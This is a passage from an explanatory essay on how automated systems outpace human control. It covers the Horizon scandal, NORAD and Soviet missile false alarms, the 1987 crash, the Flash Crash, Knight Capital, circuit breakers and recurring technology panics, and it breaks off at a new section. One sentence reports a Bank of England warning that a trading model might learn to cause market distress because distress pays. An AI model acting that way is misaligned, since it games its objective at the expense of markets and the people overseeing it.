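Subpostmasters who denied taking money couldn't show what had happened inside the system, because Fujitsu held the detailed records. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, although they could. It investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself, despite being the supposed victim.

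Horizon's general reliability was weak evidence about any branch under investigation, although in court the subpostmasters seemed to be blaming a system that worked for almost everyone. A system that handles six million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong still makes six mistakes a day. Investigators who look only at branches with unexplained losses will find those mistakes concentrated there.

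The law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Lawyers found this burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. That presumption is sensible for a clock or a speedometer, which usually fails in obvious ways, but a large program can work for years and go wrong only when someone presses a key at the wrong moment. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of such faults in Horizon.

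More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021. After a television drama caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the rest, so people did not have to appeal one by one.

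A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the system's data were accurate.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between officials and their machines an "ethics sink". They argue that people create ethics sinks by how they design the technology and the institution, and that staff must be able to check that the systems they use work. Horizon fits their argument well. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of known faults, and many of the convictions might have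 been prevented if prosecutors had been required to obtain those records and pass them to the defence. Prosecutors already had a general duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence, but the Post Office repeatedly failed to meet it.

The presumption about computers has been slower to change. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it, but Parliament had not replaced it by the end of that year. Returning to the old rule would burden prosecutors, who might have to prove that every phone and breathalyser had been working. A narrower rule could cover only complex systems and require anyone relying on such a system to hand over its error logs. Judges and lawyers would still need to be able to tell which entries mattered.

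## What happened when machines acted faster than people could respond?

Robodebt and Horizon harmed people over several years, so officials had plenty of time to stop them. Other systems can do their damage before anyone understands what is happening. A system is too fast for people to control when they cannot detect a problem, understand it and act on it before the harm is irreversible.

Suppose a chemical tank will overflow ten minutes after a valve sticks. An operator notices after four minutes, spends five finding the cause and needs three to close the valve by hand. He closes it two minutes too late, like Wiener's driver who reacts only after hitting the wall. An alarm that alerted him after one minute would give him enough time, and so would a tank that took fifteen minutes to fill. A float that shut off the flow at a set level would also work, without anyone needing to know why the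 tank was filling.

### Telegrams and the crisis of July 1914

With the telegraph, people still made the decisions, but governments had less time between one message and the next. In November 1861 an American warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. No transatlantic cable was working, so the news took almost three weeks to reach London, and Britain's demand for the envoys' release took more than two weeks to reach Washington. Tempers cooled in the meantime, and the Americans released the envoys. The historian David Nickles examines the affair in *Under the Wire* (2003), a study of how the telegraph changed diplomacy.

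Slow messages could also start a war. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions Americans most resented. Two days later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, the United States declared war on Britain.

July 1914 is the usual example of a crisis that moved too fast. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July with a 48-hour deadline, and twelve days later five great powers were at war. Stephen Kern argues in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that a rush of telegrams and telephone calls disoriented Europe's leaders. The German emperor, for instance, read Serbia's conciliatory reply on the morning of 28 July and wrote that it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram about an hour later.

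But Serbia's reply had reached Berlin the day before, and the German chancellor waited until that evening to pass a weakened version of the emperor's view to Vienna. Austria-Hungary had taken almost four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to write its ultimatum. It delivered it just as the French president was leaving Russia by sea, so that France and Russia would find it harder to confer, and it refused Russia's request for more time. Germany later gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, because its own war plan depended on defeating France before the Russian army was ready. The telegraph made such short deadlines possible, but governments chose them, and some wanted their opponents to have too little time.

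### False alarms at NORAD

Nuclear missiles left much less time to respond than any ultimatum. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles, but the radar system for detecting launches from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven. After such a launch, a president would have had about that long to decide whether to retaliate.

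On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff had been testing software that simulated one, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning system. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that underground missile crews also received a preliminary warning. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data, contacted the radar stations and found no missiles.

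The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident there was no attack, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says six. Either was quick enough for missiles launched from Soviet territory but could have been too slow for missiles launched from a submarine. Before the false alarm, NORAD's staff had asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it.

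In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused the next false alarms. NORAD's computer continuously sent other command posts the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, partly to check that the lines worked. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree on some of the times.

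At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the crews soon switched the engines off. Then the command's display showed 2,020 missiles launched from land, and another display at the Pentagon showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. Staff at every command post were convinced that the data were false, yet officers called a conference of senior commanders at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The last alert ended 33 minutes after the first signal.

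People had the right answer within three minutes but spent another half hour acting on it. Three minutes was about the shortest warning they could expect from a submarine attack. When the fault returned on 6 June, Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to start their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. Officers had checklists for responding to an attack, but none for what to do when they did not trust a display.

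The cross-check worked because it did not depend on the faulty computer. According to a 1980 US Senate report, satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, while ground radars tracked the missile itself. A single fault was unlikely to produce the same false warning in both. But an independent sensor helps only if people can check it in time and will trust it over the screen in front of them.

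President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, nearly passed on a false alarm. His military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* links them to June 1980.

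Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that more false alarms were likely but that "human safeguards" ruled out any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too confident, because a false alarm might have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would have been more likely to believe it. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Repairing the chip fault and the test procedures cost more than $16 million, but GAO found that false warnings had not stopped.

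### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer processing satellite data reported several missile launches from the United States, five by most accounts. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found no malfunction, but the satellites' pictures did not confirm a launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles and that the new system was unreliable.

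Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. Missiles from American silos would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so his superiors still had some 25 minutes. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellites' signals in difficult lighting.

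Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks Petrov judged well, but that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely even if he had been wrong. The alarm had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically. At most, its officers and the political leaders would have sent a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself order a launch. Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating, so a false alarm could not have led them to launch under that plan.

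The Soviet Union could wait until it had been attacked before retaliating because it expected enough of its weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers would escape an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. American planners were less willing to wait. By the late 1970s they had adopted an option to launch while an attack was under way, which the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thinks weakened the safeguard of first confirming that the attack was real.

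The Soviet policy had already protected against carelessness in January 1978, when the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and did not tell his superiors. This caused a false alarm of an attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning command called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the procedure for retaliation. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data of a missile launch. Relying on this option would remove much of the protection, though Podvig doubts that Russia has come to prefer it.

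### The crash of October 1987

In a stock market, harm becomes irreversible as each trade becomes final. On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6 per cent. The following January, a presidential commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady published the best-known explanation, the Brady report. The commission laid much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling as prices fall.

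In one simple version, a fund sets a floor, the lowest total value it will accept, and holds shares worth three times the amount by which it exceeds that floor. A fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million therefore holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. It is then $14 million above the floor, so it should hold $42 million in shares and must sell $12 million worth. This is sensible for a single fund, but when many funds do it together, their selling pushes prices down, and they then have to sell again.

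The Brady report estimated that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. It also found that other investors expected these sales and sold first. But prices fell that month in all 23 countries that the economist Richard Roll examined in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), and few investors outside the United States used portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American fall but is unlikely to have caused the worldwide one.

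The crash also wasn't a case of computers outpacing people. Fund managers could still decide whether to follow the formula, and much of the confusion arose because exchange computers and printers couldn't handle the number of orders. At times the ticker that reported share prices was more than an hour late, so investors were reacting to out-of-date prices.

### The Flash Crash

By 2010, computer programs did much of the trading in American shares. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4 billion. E-minis are contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the manager used a program that set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

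Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If they began passing the same contracts back and forth and volume rose to 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though nobody wanted to own more contracts. Something like this happened, according to the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, the American regulators of shares and futures. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for only moments, traded more than 27,000 E-minis but increased their holdings by only about 200.

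At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Drum (2010) quotes the official report's finding that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The rebound began with this pause, according to slides from the SEC (2010). The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to place orders. It did not remove the seller, since FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Because there was only one such pause that day, nobody can be sure that it caused the recovery.

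CME's safeguard paused trading for five seconds on 6 May 2010, which was far too short for a person to find out what had gone wrong. Regulators published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2015 American prosecutors added another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in London and placed large orders he intended to cancel. The safeguard was triggered by the danger of a large price move, whatever the cause.

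Prices of some individual shares kept collapsing after the pause, and shares in a few large companies briefly sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their pre-crash levels, which reversed some losses. But anyone who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss.

The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule that slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply. Other exchanges had no such rule, and orders could go to them instead. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this had made the flash crash of May 2010 worse. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule the SEC approved that June, which required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

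### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight set out in late July 2012 to install new software on the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on the old program.

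The old program split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the whole order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and did not retest the program. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced about four million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

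Knight's staff had more than 45 minutes to prevent this. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring tool did not display the limit and could not block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic check against that limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

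Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those too. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have been safer and would not have required anyone to understand the fault, but Knight had no clear instructions on when to do it.

A pre-trade check, which examines each order before it reaches an exchange, could have compared the orders leaving Knight's servers with the ones customers had placed. The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 requiring brokers to have such checks, and Knight's chief executive had certified in March 2012 that the firm had "processes" to comply. A market-wide circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast, would not have helped. Knight was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others, so the market as a whole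 hardly moved.

Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used data from a weekend test for real trading on the Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Like the NORAD alarm of 1979, this showed how easily a test could reach a live system. Knight corrected that error but did not examine what other faulty orders its systems could send.

### Do trading halts work?

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, as the Brady report had recommended. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent and again if it falls 13 per cent, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

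Critics argue that a circuit breaker can bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose the market is down 6 per cent and an investor needs cash that afternoon. Without a circuit breaker she could wait for a better price, but a halt might leave her unable to sell at all, so she sells at once and pushes the market closer to a halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this behaviour in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), and others have since called it the magnet effect.

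In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after they fell 7 per cent. On 7 January prices fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7 per cent within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. Prices might have fallen sharply anyway, but because the thresholds were so close together, people who had not sold before the halt had good reason to sell quickly afterwards, before the market closed.

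The American evidence is less clear. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 per cent halt stopped trading on four days, and on three of them the market closed even lower. A working group of exchanges and financial firms reviewed those days and found no significant sign of a rush to sell before the halts. Its members had an interest in defending the system, but their conclusion is plausible because the next threshold was six percentage points away.

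In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared trading halts in individual shares with similar moments when trading had continued, to estimate what would have happened without a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 per cent higher than after the comparison moments, and prices also varied more. This counts against the idea that a pause calms traders. However, exchanges often halt a share because important news is coming, and it is hard to find a comparison moment with equally important news.

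Halting trading in some shares can also distort the prices of funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Many of the funds held shares in many companies, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading. Some funds sold for far less than the shares they owned were worth.

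A trading pause is most useful when prices have fallen because a program has malfunctioned or buyers have briefly disappeared, as in the Flash Crash. It can do little when prices have fallen because of bad news that is true. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the American regulators thought CME's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. People may need an hour to judge such news, and investors who need their money can't always wait that long.

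### Automated trading in the 2020s

In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares, but a typing error created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold it in portions, and by the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares and prices had dropped across Europe. A pop-up window had shown 711 warnings, but these relied on the trader to read them, and the trader could close the window without reading to the end. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

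On 7 April 2025, with American shares falling because of new tariffs, a false report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 went from a steep loss to a gain within minutes, then dropped again when the White House denied the story. Checking the report took only a few minutes, but traders and their programs had already acted on it.

Cryptocurrency markets have fewer protections. Their exchanges trade day and night and have no common circuit breaker. They let people bet with borrowed money, and when a customer's deposit no longer covers the possible loss, software closes the bet without the customer's approval. On 10 October 2025 Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and within a day exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of such bets, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Each forced sale lowered prices and could trigger others,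 much as portfolio insurance sales had in 1987.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), the Bank of England warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a trading model would learn that it makes more money when markets are in distress, and act to cause that distress. Pre-trade limits would restrict how much any one firm's model could buy or sell, but many models could still cause a crash together while each stayed within its limits.

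## Did the earlier fears fade because they were mistaken?

People still argue about when to halt trading, but hardly anyone now objects to having share prices or government offices at all. Both once seemed unnatural. Danzig thinks the objections faded mainly because people got used to these systems. In his view, someone who calls a system "artificial" or "dehumanising" is mostly reporting that it is unfamiliar.

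One of his examples is measurement. People used to buy things by the heaping portion, but markets encouraged abstract units such as the quart, which nobody now finds cold or alien. He also quotes the novelist Douglas Adams's joke that whatever exists when you are born is natural, whatever people invent while you are young is exciting, and whatever they invent after you turn 35 is against the natural order.

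If Adams is right, a complaint can die out without anyone changing their mind. Markets took centuries to replace custom, so nobody lived through the whole change. A labourer who lost his customary right to graze a cow may have resented it until he died, while his grandchildren, who never had the right, did not miss it.

Danzig adds two qualifications. He expects worry about opacity to last longer than worry about artificiality. A system is opaque when people can't see why it produced a result. Drivers don't care how an automatic gearbox works, but people who have to check a system do care how it works. His conclusion contradicts this by listing opacity among the worries that faded. The experience of the subpostmasters, who spent years trying to find out what Horizon had done to their accounts, suggests that the worry lasts. Danzig also warns that AI leaves people less time to adapt than offices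 and markets did, since they developed controls on those over centuries.

He wrote this in January 2022, before most people had used a language model, and expected a difficult few years before AI became ordinary. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. The rise fits the difficult years he expected, but there is no sign yet of the calm that should follow.

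### Other reasons people stop complaining

Suppose villagers complain about the noise from a new railway, and ten years later nobody does. They may have got used to it, or they may still dislike the noise but think the trains are worth it. The railway company may have built a barrier, or the trains may have turned out quieter than people expected. Counting complaints can't show which of these happened, so someone has to measure the noise and look for a barrier.

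Larger fears may also have faded because what people feared happened and they accepted it, because laws or better design dealt with the problem, or because the fears were wrong.

algon33, in *the doomers were right*, a blog post from October 2025, argues that many fears people now laugh at came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make memorising long poems less important. The textile case is the strongest. Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers around 1820 and only about 10,000 by 1860. The post also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is much harder to show, and it offers no evidence. Its author thinks most of these changes were worth it, but admits that the people who gave the warnings might disagree, because they valued what was lost.

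The table gives the explanation that seems to fit each of the earlier fears best.

| Fear | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators would cheat farmers | Law dealt with much of it | Illinois took over inspection and restricted mixing, but the grades changed little |
| Offices would turn workers into cogs | It largely came true | Most large employers run on written rules and hierarchy, and few people expect otherwise |
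| Officials would escape control | Law dealt with part of it | Courts and parliaments can demand files and reasons |
| Markets would leave workers exposed | Law dealt with part of it | Social insurance softened the loss of a job |
| Scoring formulas would treat borrowers unfairly | Law dealt with part of it | American lenders must give reasons, and applicants can dispute errors |
| Computers would soon cause mass unemployment | It was wrong | American employment grew |
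| Trading programs would act too fast to control | Design dealt with part of it | Circuit breakers and pre-trade checks limit the damage |
| A false alarm would start a nuclear war | Nobody knows | No war followed, but the false alarms continued |

Law and design explain most of the cases in the table, but the table probably exaggerates how often they do, because it covers episodes that produced court cases and official inquiries. Habit also overlaps with the other explanations. Weber's fear about cogs largely came true, and people got used to what he had feared. Danzig's theory can therefore explain why a complaint stopped even when it was justified.

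### The end of the middle manager

Forecasts with a date are easier to check than general fears. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980s" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected computers to let top executives take back planning and decisions that they had delegated. They also expected there to be fewer middle managers, with many of those who remained doing routine jobs of lower status. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, summarise this as a forecast of the demise of middle management.

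This did not happen on schedule. In the 1980s the management writer Peter Drucker was still predicting that many office bureaucracies would disappear, so computers had evidently not removed them yet. Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016) cites official figures showing that the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90 per cent between 1983 and 2014. Total employment grew by about 45 per cent over the same period, so their share of all jobs rose by almost a third.

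These figures don't separate middle managers from other managers, and companies may have given the title of manager to people who manage nobody. Some of the predicted cuts also came later. *The Evolving World of Middle Management*, a textbook chapter, reports that many companies removed middle managers in the 1990s and replaced them with computers. Those who remained worked longer hours under closer monitoring, but had more autonomy than before. Leavitt and Whisler had instead expected their work to become more routine.

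The forecast was probably wrong in part because it treated the amount of information a company needs to handle as fixed. When reports become easier to produce, executives ask for more of them, and somebody has to read them. Simon's rule that a computer saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out would have been a useful warning.

### Gulick's 7.5 million workers

Time reported a more alarming forecast from a management society's dinner in New York, where Norbert Wiener was guest of honour. Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, estimated that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million American workers in ten years. The article must date from about 1950 or 1951, because it describes Wiener as little known three years earlier and UNIVAC as a product of Remington Rand, which in 1950 bought the company developing it. So Gulick's ten years ended around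 1960 or 1961.

The figure of 7.5 million was about one in eight employed Americans in 1950. Over the next ten years, civilian employment rose from about 59 million to about 66 million. Unemployment was 5.3 per cent in 1950 and 5.5 per cent in 1960, although it rose to 6.7 per cent during a recession in 1961. If Gulick meant that 7.5 million people would be left without work, he was wrong.

But "replaced" could also mean that machines would take over people's work, even if those people found other jobs. Factories employed about 12.5 million production workers in both 1950 and 1960, while their output rose by more than a third. New machinery of all kinds clearly saved a great deal of labour, but computers cannot have contributed much, since the country had only several thousand in 1960.

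Gulick also thought machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 workers. His estimate was about what machines could do, and gave little indication of how soon companies would buy them or what else the workers might do. A Remington Rand executive at the same dinner made a better forecast, although he had computers to sell. He said UNIVAC could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, but that people adopt new tools gradually.

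The warning Wiener gave that evening is harder to judge. He thought a third world war would very likely cause mass unemployment, because factories would install machines to replace men serving in the armed forces and keep the machines after the war. There was no such war, so his forecast was never tested.

People still feared automation after Gulick's deadline had passed. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* reports that some people called the slump of the late 1950s the "Automation Depression", and that President Kennedy described the replacement of workers by machines as the main domestic challenge of the 1960s. Congress responded in 1962 by paying for retraining. Employment had already grown through the 1950s, before that programme existed, so retraining cannot explain why Gulick was wrong.

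### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of American children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films. She compared these children to alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses this case to explain why people keep having the same argument about new technologies.

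In her account, adults start to worry when a technology takes up more of children's time, especially if they can blame it for an existing problem. Politicians take up the worry because it lets them look protective, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they begin with crude questions, such as whether television makes children violent. They ask only later which children are affected and by which programmes. By the time they make progress, the public has begun to worry about something newer. The cycle is "Sisyphean" because researchers start over with each new technology, as Sisyphus in the Greek myth had to start over each time his boulder rolled back down the hill.

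People often cite this history as proof that the fears were baseless. *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the American think tank ITIF, introduces Orben's work with a remark about generations of "fear mongers". *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, claims that early concerns about a technology repeatedly prove exaggerated and then inaccurate once most people use it.

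Orben found that the worries about radio, comic books, television, video games and social media faded because attention moved on, not because evidence had settled them, so their fading doesn't show they were mistaken. She also thinks somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and that by the time the harm is clear, people may depend on it too much to change it easily. The University of Cambridge reports that she and another researcher later warned that research on digital harms, including harms from AI, moves too slowly to hold companies to account.

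Parts of this account were already in dispute. In 1986 Meadowcroft and McDonald criticised the idea that researchers go through the same stages with each new medium, and some scholars think interest in an older medium fades more slowly than the cycle suggests. In 1989 the paediatrician Victor Strasburger argued that doctors should not play down television's effects just because studies had not given a simple statistical answer. He had a point, since weak studies can miss a real effect, but people could use the same argument to dismiss evidence against any fear.

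Orben's cases also mostly concern children's entertainment. They are a poor guide to bail algorithms or missile-warning systems, which parents don't see at home and which can seriously harm people who have never used them.

### Why old false alarms prove little

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. In December 1675 Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because he thought people were using them to spread reports against his government. He backed down before the order took effect. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. Charles was right that political talk in such places could be dangerous to kings, although most people today would not consider that a reason to object to coffee.

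Even if the fear of coffee had been absurd, one false alarm would be almost no evidence about another. A long list of false alarms would be better evidence, but only if it was a fair sample of past fears. Suppose that of 100 fears about new technologies, 90 came to nothing and 10 were right. People enjoy retelling foolish fears, so they remember 54 of the 90. They remember only one of the 10 accurate warnings as a fear, because the others have become part of the history of the harm. A list of the remembered fears would have 55 entries, and 98 per cent of them would be false alarms, although the true figure is 90 per cent.

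In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using it before the government noticed. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and a list of technology panics would leave out his warning. It would also leave out the requests by NORAD staff for a separate test computer before the false alarm of 1979, and the advice lawyers gave the Australian government in 2014 that averaging incomes did not fit the law. These people were specific about what was wrong and had seen the system from the inside, which may be a better sign of a good warning than how many people share it.

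Some lists also include fears that nobody has tested. Brookings dismisses Victorian unease about Babbage's computer as overwrought, but Babbage never finished a full-size machine, so nobody could find out what it would have done.

Very large disasters can also be missing from the record because they leave nobody to write it. Suppose that since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the risk of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 would be about 46 per cent. Anyone alive in 2026 would look back on 77 years without such a war, whether the risk had been 1 per cent a year or a thousand times smaller. Near misses are better evidence because people survive them, but they are easy to exaggerate. Podvig, for example, has questioned how close the 1983 alarm came to war. This gap in the record hardly affects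 smaller harms, such as stock market crashes, which leave plenty of witnesses.

People who fear a harm can also act to prevent it. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail in 2000, because they would read "00" as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people wrongly concluded that the warnings had been a hoax. In Sheffield, the date fault made a hospital computer miscalculate women's ages, and 154 pregnant women were given the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

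People should have expected a quiet New Year in 2000 whether the repairs had worked or the danger had always been small. Comparing places that took different precautions is more informative. Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. In trading, the comparison suggests that precautions do help. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker, and forced sales still spread through them in 2025.

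Without such a comparison, the absence of harm doesn't show whether the fear was mistaken or the safeguard worked. If the absence of harm were enough to prove that a safeguard worked, anyone could take credit for preventing any disaster that didn't happen.

### Reading old warnings as prophecy

People who want to take AI risks seriously can make the opposite mistake, treating each old warning as a prediction that has come true or soon will. This is easiest with vague warnings. As *the doomers were right* observes, people said coffee shops would destroy society when they could have said that rebels would meet there. If some rebels then meet in a coffee shop, a generous reader can call the warning correct, even though society survived.

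Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, after the First World War, writers across the West suddenly feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. They had good reason to fear another war. The Second World War killed several times as many people as the First, but civilisation survived that too. Whether these writers seem to have been right depends on whether a reader remembers their fear of worse weapons or their prediction that civilisation would end.

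People are also tempted to count only the successful predictions in Dubarle's 1948 review of *Cybernetics*. Machines did learn to play chess, as he expected, but no world state uses them to manage everyone's behaviour. Being right about chess doesn't make his world state more likely, because a population doesn't have fixed rules as a game does.

An old warning is more useful when it explains how the harm would happen, because later readers can check whether the same conditions hold. Wiener gave such an explanation in his 1960 warning about fast machines. Knight Capital's engineers later faced the problem he described, though their experience isn't evidence for his larger claim about machines dominating people.

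## Are bureaucracies, markets and companies the same kind of thing as AI?

Old warnings about bureaucracies and markets apply to AI only as far as AI resembles those institutions. Several writers think the resemblance is close, but they disagree about what AI has in common with them, and some of their claims contradict each other.

People can do a program's work. By January 1956 Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had designed Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, but their computer had not arrived. Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students in a university building and gave each a card with one part of the program on it. Each person followed their card whenever another part called on it, and together they proved theorems in logic. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, tells this story to show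 how hard it can be to tell an organisation from an information-processing system. But the children did not need to understand the theorems, while most organisations require more understanding from the people in them.

### Kepler's work and Newton's

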